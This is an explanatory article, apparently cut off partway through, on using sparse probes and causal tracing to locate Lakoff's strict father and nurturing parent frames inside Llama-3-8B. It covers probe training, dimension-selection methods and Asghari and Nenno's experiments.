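# Locating a socio-political frame inside a language model with sparse probes

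## Frames, hidden states and probes: what the question means

A large language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word, and computes the next word from them. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work inside, want to know which numbers represent which concepts. One of their tools is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from these numbers. A sparse probe uses only a few of them. If it still predicts the property accurately, the model may represent that property in those few numbers.

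Researchers have mostly probed for fairly concrete properties. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for more than 100, including the programming language of a source file, the tense of a verb and the occupation of a named person. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, Asghari and Nenno (2025) applied the method to something much less concrete, the "strict father" and "nurturing parent" frames, and reported single numbers inside Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that are associated with each. The meaning of that claim depends on what counts as a frame and what counts as a location in the model.

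### What a frame is

The idea of a frame has roots in linguistics, where Fillmore (1982), in *Frame Semantics*, used the word for a system of concepts so closely connected that nobody can understand one without the structure it belongs to. Mentioning one brings the others to mind. *What is Frame Semantics?*, a short introduction, lists the basic parts of the standard example, a commercial transaction: a buyer, a seller, money and goods. "Buy", "sell", "pay" and "charge" all draw on this scene but emphasize different parts of it. Anyone who reads "she bought a bicycle" knows that there was a seller and a price, though the sentence mentions neither.

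Communication researchers use "frame" in a broader sense. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned their aggression as atheistic and recommended that the United States support the other side. A text can carry the frame without doing all four.

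The two family frames come from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in *Moral Politics* that people understand the nation as a family and apply their ideas about good parenting to politics. In the strict father family, as Lakoff describes it in Psychotherapy Networker's *Red Speak, Blue Speak*, the father is the ultimate authority and must maintain his authority, by force if necessary, over children who start out "bad" because they do whatever feels good. The nurturing parent family (Lakoff usually writes "nurturant parent") puts care first. Both models contain moral strength, self-interest and nurturance, according to The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Moral Politics*, *Examining Morals in Politics and the Media*. The strict father model ranks strength first and nurturance last, in the service of the other two, and the nurturing parent model reverses the order. A strict father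 text can therefore be full of love for the child, and much of the difference between the frames lies in which values serve the others.

The evidence that Lakoff's theory fits actual people is mixed. *Family metaphors and moral intuitions* (2008) examined life stories from 128 highly religious and politically active adults. As the theory predicts, conservatives tended to portray authority figures as strict enforcers of moral rules, but liberals were no more likely than conservatives to describe nurturant ones. A probing experiment can still use the frames if readers can sort texts by them, even if the frames don't reliably classify people.

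Scholars also disagree about where frames are. Lakoff calls them "mental structures that shape the way we see the world", and Asghari and Nenno follow him. Van Gorp (2007), in *The Constructionist Approach to Framing*, places frames in the shared culture and prefers to call the structure in a person's head a schema. Again, the experimenter does not have to settle the dispute, because a probe receives only activations and labels.

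### Why a frame is harder to find than a topic

Unlike topics, frames often don't come with their own vocabulary. Van Gorp points out that journalists can frame one topic in several ways and apply one frame to many topics. He gives six ways to cover the opening of a reception centre for asylum seekers: as misgovernment, as an intrusion by suspicious strangers, as a sign of hospitality, as an opportunity for the neighbourhood, as shelter for innocent victims, or as a nuisance in a badly chosen spot. All six articles would contain the word "asylum", so a search for that word would not separate the victim frame from the other five. It could also miss the victim frame in coverage of domestic violence, where the word may never occur.

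A frame can change while the facts stay the same. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22 percent when it was described as leading to 400 deaths. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. This is a difficulty for any detector that works by finding what is present.

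A frame can also shape a speech without the speaker stating it. Cienki (2005), in *Metaphor in the "Strict Father" and "Nurturant Parent" cognitive models*, looked for Lakoff's two models in televised debates between two US presidential candidates. He found few metaphors that expressed the models directly, but many expressions, mostly non-metaphorical, that follow from them. For example, a call for tougher criminal sentences because people must learn responsibility follows from the strict father model without mentioning a father.

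One text can evoke several frames. Asghari and Nenno mention a story in which a father checks his child's homework, which is both discipline and care. Finding one frame therefore doesn't rule out the other, and a researcher has to test for each separately.

Asghari and Nenno suspect that frames like "buy" are close to complicated patterns of word co-occurrence, which transformers learn well, while socio-political frames need further levels of abstraction. That seems plausible, and it creates the main hazard in probing for a socio-political frame, because simpler features usually occur with it. For example, strict father stories mention fathers and punishment, so a classifier that has only learned to detect "punishment" will seem for quite a while to have learned the frame.

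### The hidden state

Llama-3-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through 32 layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each block computes an update and adds it:

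h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + feedforward(h′)

The next layer receives h″ and does the same. At any depth, then, the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, or the hidden state. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step in front of each block.)

Dimensions and neurons are easy to confuse. A dimension is one coordinate of the residual stream, one of the 4,096 numbers. A neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward block. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando and colleagues write the block's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. A neuron's fixed vector can affect many dimensions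 at once, so a neuron does not correspond to a single dimension. Most of what Gurnee and colleagues found concerns neurons and does not automatically apply to dimensions.

A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions. A text's position along the direction with weights u₁ to u₄₀₉₆ is u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆. A single dimension is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

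### The probe and its score

The usual probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression. Take the hidden state h at one layer and one token, and compute

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one per dimension, b is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text evokes the frame. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5; when it is 2, p is 0.88; and when it is −2, p is 0.12. The researcher fits w and b on labelled texts, leaving the language model unchanged, and then checks the predictions on texts left out of the fitting.

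The probe uses dimension i if its weight wᵢ is non-zero and ignores it otherwise. If hᵢ rises by one unit and the other dimensions stay the same, the odds in favour of the frame are multiplied by exp(wᵢ), so a weight of 0.7 about doubles them. The weights describe the probe, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that even a highly accurate probe demonstrates a correlation between activations and labels and gives no evidence that the model uses the information. A zero weight also doesn't prove that a dimension carries no information about the frame. If two dimensions carry the same information, a probe that may keep only one of them will drop the other.

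A k-sparse probe can give non-zero weights to at most k dimensions, whereas a dense probe can weight all of them. With k = 1, the probe classifies an input by whether the value of a single dimension i is above or below −b/wᵢ.

To score a probe, count the true positives (TP, frame texts that it flags), the false positives (FP, other texts that it flags) and the false negatives (FN, frame texts that it misses). Then

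precision = TP/(TP + FP)

recall = TP/(TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that evoke the frame, and recall is the share of frame texts that the probe flags. F1 combines them and is closer to the lower of the two.

A probe that has learned nothing can still get an F1 well above zero. Suppose that 50 texts evoke the frame, 50 do not, and the probe answers yes every time. Then TP = 50, FP = 50 and FN = 0, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.67. An F1 of 0.80 on balanced classes is respectable, but it is only 0.13 above this baseline. The baseline also depends on the mix of texts. If only one text in ten evoked the frame, always answering yes would score 0.18.

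Precision and recall are also worth examining separately. Gurnee and colleagues read high recall with low precision as a sign that the feature is broader than the label or that the units respond to several things. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature. For example, a dimension that tracked authority in general would flag nearly every strict father story, but it would also flag stories about dictators. This would lower its precision only if the comparison texts included such stories.

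### Four things "localise" can mean

Llama-3-8B produces 3,200 residual-stream vectors for a 100-token text, one for each token at each layer, or about 13 million numbers in total. "Localising" a frame can mean narrowing these down in different ways.

Localising the frame to a layer means naming a depth in the network, which still leaves about 410,000 numbers. Localising it to a token position means naming a place in the text, such as the last token of the prompt. A layer and a token position together identify one vector of 4,096 numbers, and localising the frame to a dimension means picking one of those numbers.

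The remaining sense concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and writes it into the current token's vector. A claim that a frame depends on a certain head therefore describes the route by which information reaches that vector, but does not specify how the vector encodes it.

Locating a frame in one sense does little to locate it in another. A frame could be readable at only one layer and one token and still be spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions there. Asghari and Nenno make claims about layer, token and dimension, and their claim about dimension is by far the boldest.

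### An axis or a diagonal

In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two dimensions, so each text is a point on a graph. Texts that evoke the frame are, on average, 3 units away from texts that don't, and other differences between the texts scatter the points by about 1 unit along each axis.

If the 3-unit shift runs along the horizontal axis, only the first number carries information about the frame. This is a localised feature. A threshold on that number sorts about 93 percent of the texts correctly, provided the scatter follows a bell curve. If the shift runs along the diagonal instead, at 45 degrees, each number moves by only 2.1 units. This is a distributed feature. A probe that weighs both numbers equally still sorts 93 percent correctly, and a probe that uses only one sorts about 86 percent. A one-number probe can therefore score well even when it doesn't read along the direction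 of the shift.

A one-dimension probe loses more accuracy as the shift is spread over more dimensions. If the same shift is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each moves by 3/64, or about 0.05 units. The right weighted sum still classifies 93 percent of the texts correctly, compared with 51 percent for the best single dimension. So a one-dimension probe that does well is evidence against a perfectly even spread, but it is much less informative about the cases between an even spread and a single axis.

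If a second feature lies along the other diagonal of the graph paper, both features change both numbers, and the first number alone is not enough to tell which feature changed it. A dimension or neuron that responds to several unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic. No information is lost, because the diagonals are at right angles, so a probe along either one reads only its own feature.

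Three features in a two-dimensional space cannot all have directions at right angles to each other. If the directions are set 120 degrees apart, a reading along one picks up minus one half of whatever is present along another. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting cross-talk interference. It stays tolerable when features are rare and seldom occur together, and in the toy models that Ferrando and colleagues review, rarity is what causes superposition. Because there are more features than axes, some dimensions must be polysemantic.

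There may be no reason for features to align with the axes of the residual stream. Even if some do, a model trained on much of the internet has surely learned more concepts than the stream's 4,096 axes, so not every concept can have its own axis, and the two theories of parenting might not have one. The dimension that best picks out strict father stories may well also vary with things that have nothing to do with fathers.

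## How a sparse probe is trained and how it chooses its dimensions

To train a sparse probe, a researcher labels a set of texts, runs them through the language model, and records each text's hidden state at one layer and one token position. The researcher then puts the dimensions of the hidden states on a common scale and sets some texts aside for testing. The researcher uses the remaining texts to choose k dimensions and fit a logistic regression to those dimensions alone, then scores the regression on the texts set aside.

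A dense probe needs all of these steps except choosing the columns, which is the computationally hard step. But the choice of texts matters at least as much, because if two concepts always occur together in the labelled texts, no method of choosing columns can separate them.

### Negative examples

Gurnee and colleagues describe two datasets that would mislead a researcher looking for where a model represents that someone is a politician, a feature they call is_politician. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron that responds to everything political (is_political) will sort the names as well as one that responds only to politicians. If the dataset instead contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person (is_person) will do well, because few random tokens concern people. Both datasets have the same positive examples,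 so the negatives determine which wrong neurons the probe could select.

In their own datasets, the negatives resemble the positives in some specific way. To find neurons for compound terms, they built a dataset for each of 21 terms. The one for "social security" has 2,000 passages that end in the term, 4,000 in which another word follows "social", and 4,000 in which another word precedes "security". A neuron that responds to "social" alone would therefore produce thousands of false positives. For verb tense, they took the negatives only from other verbs. For the numerators of fractions, they took half of the negatives from denominators and half from random tokens, which guards against both kinds of mistake in the politician example.

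Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) ran into the same problem in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, when they looked for genes whose activity distinguishes colon tumours from normal colon tissue. Normal samples tend to contain more muscle cells than tumour samples, and with 31 training samples, a smooth muscle gene ranked first. It separated the samples well but presumably had nothing to do with cancer. When they trained on all 62 samples, the highest-ranked smooth muscle gene fell to 41st place under their new method, recursive feature elimination, but only to 5th place under a method that scored each gene separately. More data probably helped because a few tumours were rich in muscle and a few normal samples were not. If every strict father text in a dataset mentioned a father and no other text did, more of the same data would not help.

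### Matched pairs for a frame

A matched pair is two texts that differ in the frame and in as little else as possible. For the two family frames, both texts can begin with the same misbehaving child:

*Leo kicked a ball through the kitchen window after his mother had told him twice to stop. She took away his bicycle for a month and told him that rules are there to be obeyed.*

*Leo kicked a ball through the kitchen window after his mother had told him twice to stop. She sat down next to him, asked what had upset him, and helped him sweep up the glass.*

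The child, the parent and the offence are the same in both texts, so a dimension that tracks any of them can't separate the two. Texts that a language model writes freely aren't matched in this way. In two of Asghari and Nenno's sample stories, the strict parent is a father whose daughter is late for dinner, and the nurturing parent is a mother whose children do nothing wrong. A probe trained to tell such stories apart could succeed by detecting mothers or misbehaviour.

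Even in a perfectly matched pair, the frame is confounded with punishment, because one child loses his bicycle and the other doesn't, so other texts have to separate the two. Texts in which a referee sends a player off or a court fines a company contain punishment without a strict father, and they belong among the negatives. A text in which a father refuses to help his son with a difficult job, because struggling with it will make him strong, contains the frame without punishment. The hardest cases are pairs in which both parents are strict and affectionate and only the order of their priorities differs. One parent hugs the child as a reward for taking the punishment well, and the other sets a limit so that the child will feel safe. If Lakoff is right that both models contain the same values in a different order, these pairs test for the frame itself.

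The dataset should probably also include some texts about politics, since Lakoff claims that people apply the family models to the nation. For example, a government short of money could cut benefits so that people learn to support themselves, or protect benefits because people depend on them. A dimension that separates Leo's punishment from his comfort but not these two policies might represent only household discipline.

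Matching also makes the estimate less noisy. The average difference between the two texts of a pair equals the difference between the two class means, but whatever the two texts have in common cancels out. Both texts of a pair should go in the training set or both in the test set, so that no test scenario appears in training.

### Choosing a layer and a token position

A frame belongs to a whole text, but the model computes a vector for each token, so the researcher has to reduce many vectors to one. The simplest option is to use the last token's vector. It is the only one that can reflect the entire text, because attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. Asghari and Nenno probed the last token at layer 17. However, this vector also depends heavily on which token comes last. If the strict father texts tend to end in a quotation mark and the others in a full stop, the probe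 may learn to detect punctuation rather than the frame. Ending every text with the same sentence or instruction avoids this.

The researcher can instead take the mean or the maximum of each dimension over all the tokens. Suppose some dimension in a 100-token story is 5 units above its usual value on the four tokens that describe a punishment. The mean rises by 4 × 5/100 = 0.2, which is easy to miss, while the maximum can rise by as much as 5. But the maximum also picks up any stray high value, and long texts have more chances to produce one, so the texts in the two classes should have similar lengths. Gurnee and colleagues used the mean to identify the language of a passage, and they point out that averaging makes a neuron that responds only to French nouns look much like one that responds to French in general.

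For matched pairs, averaging over the whole text also dilutes the difference between the two texts. Tokens receive no information from later tokens, so the sentence about the window produces exactly the same vectors in both of Leo's stories. The average should therefore start where the texts diverge.

To choose a layer, one can train a probe at every layer and compare their scores. Gurnee and colleagues did this and reported the best held-out score for each feature, but the best of 32 noisy scores will be somewhat too high. It is safer to pick the layer on a separate validation set and use the test set only once.

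### Standardising and splitting

The researcher standardises each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each dimension then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a weight of 0.5 on any dimension adds half a unit of evidence for each standard deviation above the mean. The researcher should calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training texts only, then use the same two numbers to standardise the test texts.

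The choice of dimensions must also use only the training texts. An easy mistake is to choose them on all the data before splitting it, which inflates accuracy on the held-out texts. With 40 texts per class and 4,096 columns of random numbers, unrelated to the labels and to each other, the column that differs most between the classes will differ by about 0.85 standard deviations. A threshold on that column will classify about 66 percent of the held-out texts correctly, but only because the choice of column used those texts too. If the choice uses only the training texts, held-out accuracy falls to chance, about 50 percent.

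### Six rules for selecting dimensions

For k = 1, a computer can quickly fit a probe on each of the 4,096 dimensions and keep the best. There are about 9.6 quadrillion possible subsets when k = 5, which is too many to try, so every practical method takes some shortcut.

The class mean difference method scores each dimension by the absolute difference between its average over frame texts and its average over the other texts, then keeps the k highest-scoring dimensions. This needs only averaging and sorting. Because the method scores every dimension separately, it may keep several that carry the same information.

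**Mutual information** scores each dimension by how much its value reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 bit if the dimension determines the label in a balanced dataset. This method can detect patterns that averages miss. For example, a dimension might be near 0 for ordinary texts and either near +3 or near −3 for frame texts, equally often. The class means are equal, but the dimension identifies the frame perfectly. A logistic regression can't use this dimension well, though, because a single threshold catches only half of the frame texts. This method also scores dimensions separately, so it too can choose redundant ones.

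**L1 penalty.** Fit a dense probe, but instead of minimising only the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, minimise

loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

Under the L1 penalty, a weight moves away from zero only if the loss falls by more than λ for each unit of weight, so many weights stay at exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues rank the dimensions by the size of their weights in such a probe and keep the top k. The penalty also shrinks the weights that should be large, and the probe can include other dimensions to compensate. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) simulated data in which 30 of 1,000 features determined the labels. As they added data, the L1 method found all 30, but it still included many irrelevant features when they used validation scores to choose how many to keep.

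**Recursive feature elimination** fits a probe to all the dimensions, drops the one with the smallest squared weight, and repeats until k remain. Guyon and colleagues justify the squared weight as an estimate of how much worse the fit would be without that dimension. The estimate is only good for removing one dimension at a time, because each removal changes how much the others matter to the fit, so the method refits before the next removal. To save time, it can drop many dimensions per round. Guyon and colleagues halved the number of genes each round in one experiment, and at that rate going from 4,096 dimensions to one would take twelve rounds.

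**Adaptive thresholding**, a method from Gurnee and colleagues, is similar to elimination. It lowers k on a fixed schedule. At each stage it fits a logistic regression with a mix of L1 and squared penalties, keeps the dimensions with the largest weights, and fits again. A single run produces a probe for every k on the schedule, which makes it easy to plot accuracy against sparsity.

**Optimal sparse probing.** All the other rules can miss the best subset when k is greater than 1. Optimal sparse probing finds it and proves that it is the best, using a cutting-plane algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues. Let c(s) be the lowest loss that a probe can reach with the subset s, including a squared penalty on its weights. The algorithm works as follows:

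1. Start from a reasonable subset s₁, such as one that the L1 method suggests, and fit a probe to it. This gives c(s₁) and also a slope for every dimension, which says how quickly the loss would change if that dimension came in or went out.
2. Use the slopes to draw a flat surface that touches c at s₁. Because c is convex (bowl-shaped), it never dips below this surface, so the surface gives a minimum possible loss for every subset, including the ones that nobody has fitted.
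3. Find the subset whose minimum possible loss is lowest, fit a probe to it, and add the surface that touches c there.
4. Stop when the lowest possible loss according to all the surfaces equals the loss of a subset already fitted. No other subset can do better.

If the best subset so far has a loss of 30 and the surfaces show that no subset can have a lower loss, the algorithm can stop, even if it has fitted only twenty subsets out of quadrillions. On data from 1,145 lung cancer patients with 14,858 genes each, the method used by Bertsimas and colleagues needed 50 genes to tell two types of tumour apart, while the L1 method needed 171. The predictions from the 50 genes were almost as good.

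The guarantee is only that no other subset fits the training texts better under the chosen penalty. With few texts, the best-fitting subset may well be the wrong one. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, the algorithm reached its three-minute time limit on small samples and failed to recover the right features. With large samples, it finished in seconds and found them.

Whichever rule selects the k dimensions, the last step is to fit a new logistic regression on those dimensions alone. The earlier weights are no longer right, because they were fitted with the other dimensions present.

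### A worked elimination

For example, a hidden state might have only three dimensions. The two classes, frame texts and other texts, are equally common. The frame texts average 1.0 higher than the other texts on dimension 1, 0.9 higher on dimension 2 and 0.7 higher on dimension 3. Within each class, each dimension follows a bell curve with variance 1, dimensions 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and dimension 3 is independent of both.

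The ideal weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the vector of mean differences. Here that works out as

w₁ = (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.78

w₂ = (0.9 − 0.8 × 1.0)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.28

w₃ = 0.7

Dimension 2 separates the classes better on its own than dimension 3 does, but it has a much smaller weight because dimension 1 already contains most of the information dimension 2 could add.

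To get the accuracy of a probe with its ideal weights, multiply each weight by the mean difference of its dimension, add up the products, and take the square root to get D. The accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below D/2 standard deviations. For dimensions 1 and 3, the refitted weights are 1.0 and 0.7, so D² = 1.0 + 0.49 = 1.49, D/2 = 0.61, and the accuracy is 73 percent. The same calculation gives these results for every subset:

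| Dimensions in the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 1 and 2 | 69% |
| 1 and 3 | 73% |
| 2 and 3 | 72% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 73% |

For k = 2, recursive feature elimination drops dimension 2 and keeps dimensions 1 and 3, which give 73 percent accuracy. The mean difference rule keeps dimensions 1 and 2 because they have the largest differences, but they give 69 percent accuracy, hardly better than dimension 1 alone.

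If dimension 3 is instead measured in units that make all its values ten times larger, its mean difference becomes 7 and its variance becomes 100, so its weight is 7/100 = 0.07. The three-dimension probe makes the same predictions as before. But 0.07 is now the smallest weight, so elimination drops dimension 3 first and keeps dimensions 1 and 2, which give an accuracy of 69 percent. The mean difference rule makes the opposite error. It ranks dimension 3 first because of its difference of 7, though dimension 3 is the weakest of the three on its own. Standardising the dimensions prevents both errors.

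Elimination worked correctly in the original units, but dimension 2, which it removed, classifies 67 percent of the texts correctly by itself. Without dimension 1, a probe on dimensions 2 and 3 would reach 72 percent. So dimension 2 carries the concept, and its elimination shows only that the probe can do without it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sparse probing can overlook redundant neurons in this way. They suggest iterative pruning, which means removing the chosen neurons and searching again to see which neurons replace them.

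Chance can also determine which of two redundant dimensions gets reported. With 40 texts per class, dimension 2 will look better than dimension 1 in about one sample in four, and elimination will then usually keep dimension 2 instead. Two researchers who both run the method correctly on different samples could therefore name different dimensions.

Elimination down to a single dimension can also miss the best one, because, as Guyon and colleagues warn, the features that remain longest are not necessarily the most relevant individually. Suppose that dimension A has a mean difference of 1.0, that dimensions B and C each have 0.8, and that A has a correlation of 0.6 with both, while B and C are independent of each other. The ideal weights are 0.14 for A and 0.71 for each of the others, so elimination drops A first. It ends with B or C, which gives 66 percent accuracy, when A alone would have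 given 69 percent. To find the best single dimension, it is therefore better to test each one individually, which takes little compute.

### Which rule to use

Gurnee and colleagues compared several of these rules on their language-model neurons. They averaged the held-out F1 over all models and features, taking the best layer each time:

| Selection rule | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 5 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
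|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 32 |
| L1 penalty | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 53 |

The rules that use the labels are within about two points of each other at every k, so the paper bases its recommendations on other needs. It recommends the mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of k, and optimal sparse probing for a formal guarantee, though this takes more computing time. It also suggests combining them, using a fast rule to find promising neurons and layers and the optimal method to check and improve the result.

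The comparison probably understates the differences between the rules. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, and only 50 for optimal sparse probing. This filter may have removed neurons that are useful only in combination with others before any of the methods could select them. The optimal method also often reached its 60-second limit before it could prove that its selection was optimal. The table doesn't include adaptive thresholding or recursive feature elimination.

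Methods with similar scores can also choose different features. On leukaemia data, Guyon and colleagues found that elimination and a variant of the mean difference rule shared at most a quarter of their genes when each chose 16 or fewer.

### A good classifier can hide a poor ranking

In the table, a probe that uses eight randomly chosen neurons still reaches an F1 of 0.76, so a respectable score is weak evidence that the selection rule found the right neurons.

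Researchers commonly use the same classifier to rank the dimensions and to show that the top-ranked ones predict well. A high score can then come from a good ranking or from a classifier that predicts well despite a bad one. To separate these, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) pairs each of two classifiers with each of three rankings. Its "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of the hidden state in multilingual BERT, an older language model. One classifier is linear and ranks dimensions by the size of its weights. The other fits bell curves to the data and ranks dimensions by adding them one at a time, choosing whichever helps most. The third ranking is the plain mean difference, which needs no classifier. Antverg and Belinkov also tested each ranking in reverse, as well as a random order.

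Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier with random or even reversed dimensions did better than the other with its own top choices, at least beyond a certain number of dimensions. Anyone who had compared only the two complete methods would have credited the winner with finding better dimensions. The bell-curve classifier was also better at learning labels assigned to words at random, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from memorising. When limited to a few dimensions, the linear classifier did better with the bell-curve method's ranking than with its own.

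The classifier doesn't always matter this much. Guyon and colleagues had done a similar swap on their leukaemia data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both of their classifiers diagnosed all 34 test patients correctly with the best set of genes from elimination, and 33 with the best set from the rival ranking. Their significance test gave that one-patient difference only 84 percent confidence.

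A one-dimension probe is only a threshold, so it can do little to make up for a badly chosen dimension. The risk that the classifier will mask a bad choice grows with k, the number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that optimal sparse probing removes this problem because it finds the best subset for a given classifier, so no other ranking could do better. That is true for the training loss, but it doesn't help with the redundant dimensions in the worked example, where the best subset and the runner-up differ by about one text in a hundred. A more practical safeguard is to keep the classifier fixed and compare its results on the chosen dimensions, random ones and the lowest-ranked ones.

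Antverg and Belinkov also compared the rankings by altering the selected dimensions inside the model and observing how its predictions changed. The mean difference ranking, which had usually produced the worst probes, did best in most cases. For grammatical gender in Spanish at layer 2, altering 50 dimensions from the mean difference ranking made the model produce the right word in the wrong gender 37 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for 50 dimensions from the linear ranking. The comparison somewhat favored the mean difference ranking, because each dimension was altered in proportion to its mean difference, so the dimensions at the top of that ranking changed the most.

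## The experiment on the strict father and nurturing parent frames

Asghari and Nenno used recursive feature elimination to look for the strict father and nurturing parent frames in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their study, which they describe as exploratory, seems to be the only one that has applied a sparse probe to socio-political frames. They presented it at a workshop in 2024, so the models date from that year or earlier, and posted it online in October 2025.

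The study has four experiments. In the first, language models wrote texts meant to evoke particular frames, and the second tested whether other models could recognise the frames in those texts. The third traced how a frame's name affects the model's next word, and the fourth trained the probe.

### The texts

Asghari and Nenno chose ten frames in five opposing pairs. One pair is the strict father and the nurturing parent. The other four contrast hostile groups with a shared community, enlightenment with a society of manipulated images, mastery over nature with nature's unpredictability, and information that spreads like a virus with information that people filter through their own beliefs.

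The texts meant to evoke each frame came from five models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and four much smaller open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Vicuna-7B and Yi-6B-Chat. Each model had to write a short original story, pick a passage from the Bible and describe a science fiction story. The prompts included the frame's name but no explanation of it. GPT-4 produced one text of each kind per frame, and the other models produced two each, which makes 27 texts per frame and 270 in total.

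Two annotators judged whether each text was coherent, whether it evoked the intended frame, and whether any quotation was faithful to its source. They agreed 88 percent of the time, and a third annotator settled the disagreements. If the figure refers to the question about the frame, and each annotator accepted about 70 percent of the texts, they would have agreed on 58 percent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would then have achieved about 70 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is good for such an abstract concept. However, they knew which frame each text was supposed to evoke, and checking for a known frame is easier than naming one unprompted.

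The annotators accepted 189 of the 270 texts. GPT-4 succeeded 90 percent of the time and Vicuna 55 percent. Original stories did much better (88 percent) than Bible passages (60 percent) or science fiction (62 percent). The annotators accepted 24 of the 27 nurturing parent texts and 19 of the 27 strict father texts. Many of the rejected texts came close to the intended frame. For example, the annotators thought a dictator resembled a strict father but wasn't the same.

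Those near misses would have been very useful negative examples for the probe, but the control group consisted of texts that evoked one of the other eight frames.

### Whether the models recognise the frames

In the second experiment, Asghari and Nenno tested zero-shot recognition, where the prompt contains no worked examples. They first asked models to list the main frames in each text, but the answers were hard to score because a text can evoke several frames, including some outside the study. They then asked models to rate, as a percentage, how much each text evoked the strict father frame and how much it evoked the nurturing parent frame. They counted a frame as recognised if its rating was 80 percent or more.

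They used only texts that the annotators had accepted and left out Vicuna's, which left 16 strict father texts, 20 nurturing parent texts and 120 others. Many of the family texts gave the answer away by naming the frame or calling the parent strict or nurturing. Asghari and Nenno therefore rephrased these by hand to remove "strict" and every word beginning with "nurtur". The table shows how many texts each model flagged:

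| Texts | Frame flagged | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strict father | strict father | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| 16 strict father | nurturing parent | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 20 nurturing parent | strict father | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 20 nurturing parent | nurturing parent | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| 120 others | strict father | 17 | 10 | 38 |
| 120 others | nurturing parent | 18 | 3 | 74 |

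Llama-3-70B recognised every family text. Some of its extra flags may be correct, since a story can contain both discipline and care. Llama-2-7B was much less discriminating and found a nurturing parent in 74 of the 120 other texts. Its percentages correlated at only 0.19 with Llama-3-70B's, compared with 0.72 for Llama-3-8B's.

The results for Llama-3-8B matter most because Asghari and Nenno later probed that model. Its strict father answers are fairly specific, since it flagged 88 percent of the strict father texts and about 10 percent of everything else. Its nurturing parent answers are not specific, since it flagged 85 percent of the nurturing parent texts but also 81 percent of the strict father texts, and 3 percent of the others. This is roughly how a model would answer if it were detecting parents of any kind. Llama-3-8B may still distinguish the two families internally, because a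 model can represent a distinction that it doesn't express. But its answers are a reason to check whether a nurturing parent probe detects anything more specific than parenting.

### Tracing the frame's name

Before training a probe, Asghari and Nenno had to choose a layer and a token. They used causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced to find where a model recalls facts. It works by destroying some information in the prompt and then restoring one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring the right answer back. For the strict father frame, the steps are:

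1. Give the model the prompt *In the "strict father" frame, misbehavior is met with* and save the hidden state of every token at every layer. The model continues with "punishment and discipline".
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the tokens of the frame's name with random noise before the first layer. The model no longer gives a sensible answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token overwrite the hidden state with the one saved in step 1. The layers above then compute as usual.
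4. Record the probability of "punishment", and repeat step 3 for every other combination of layer and token.

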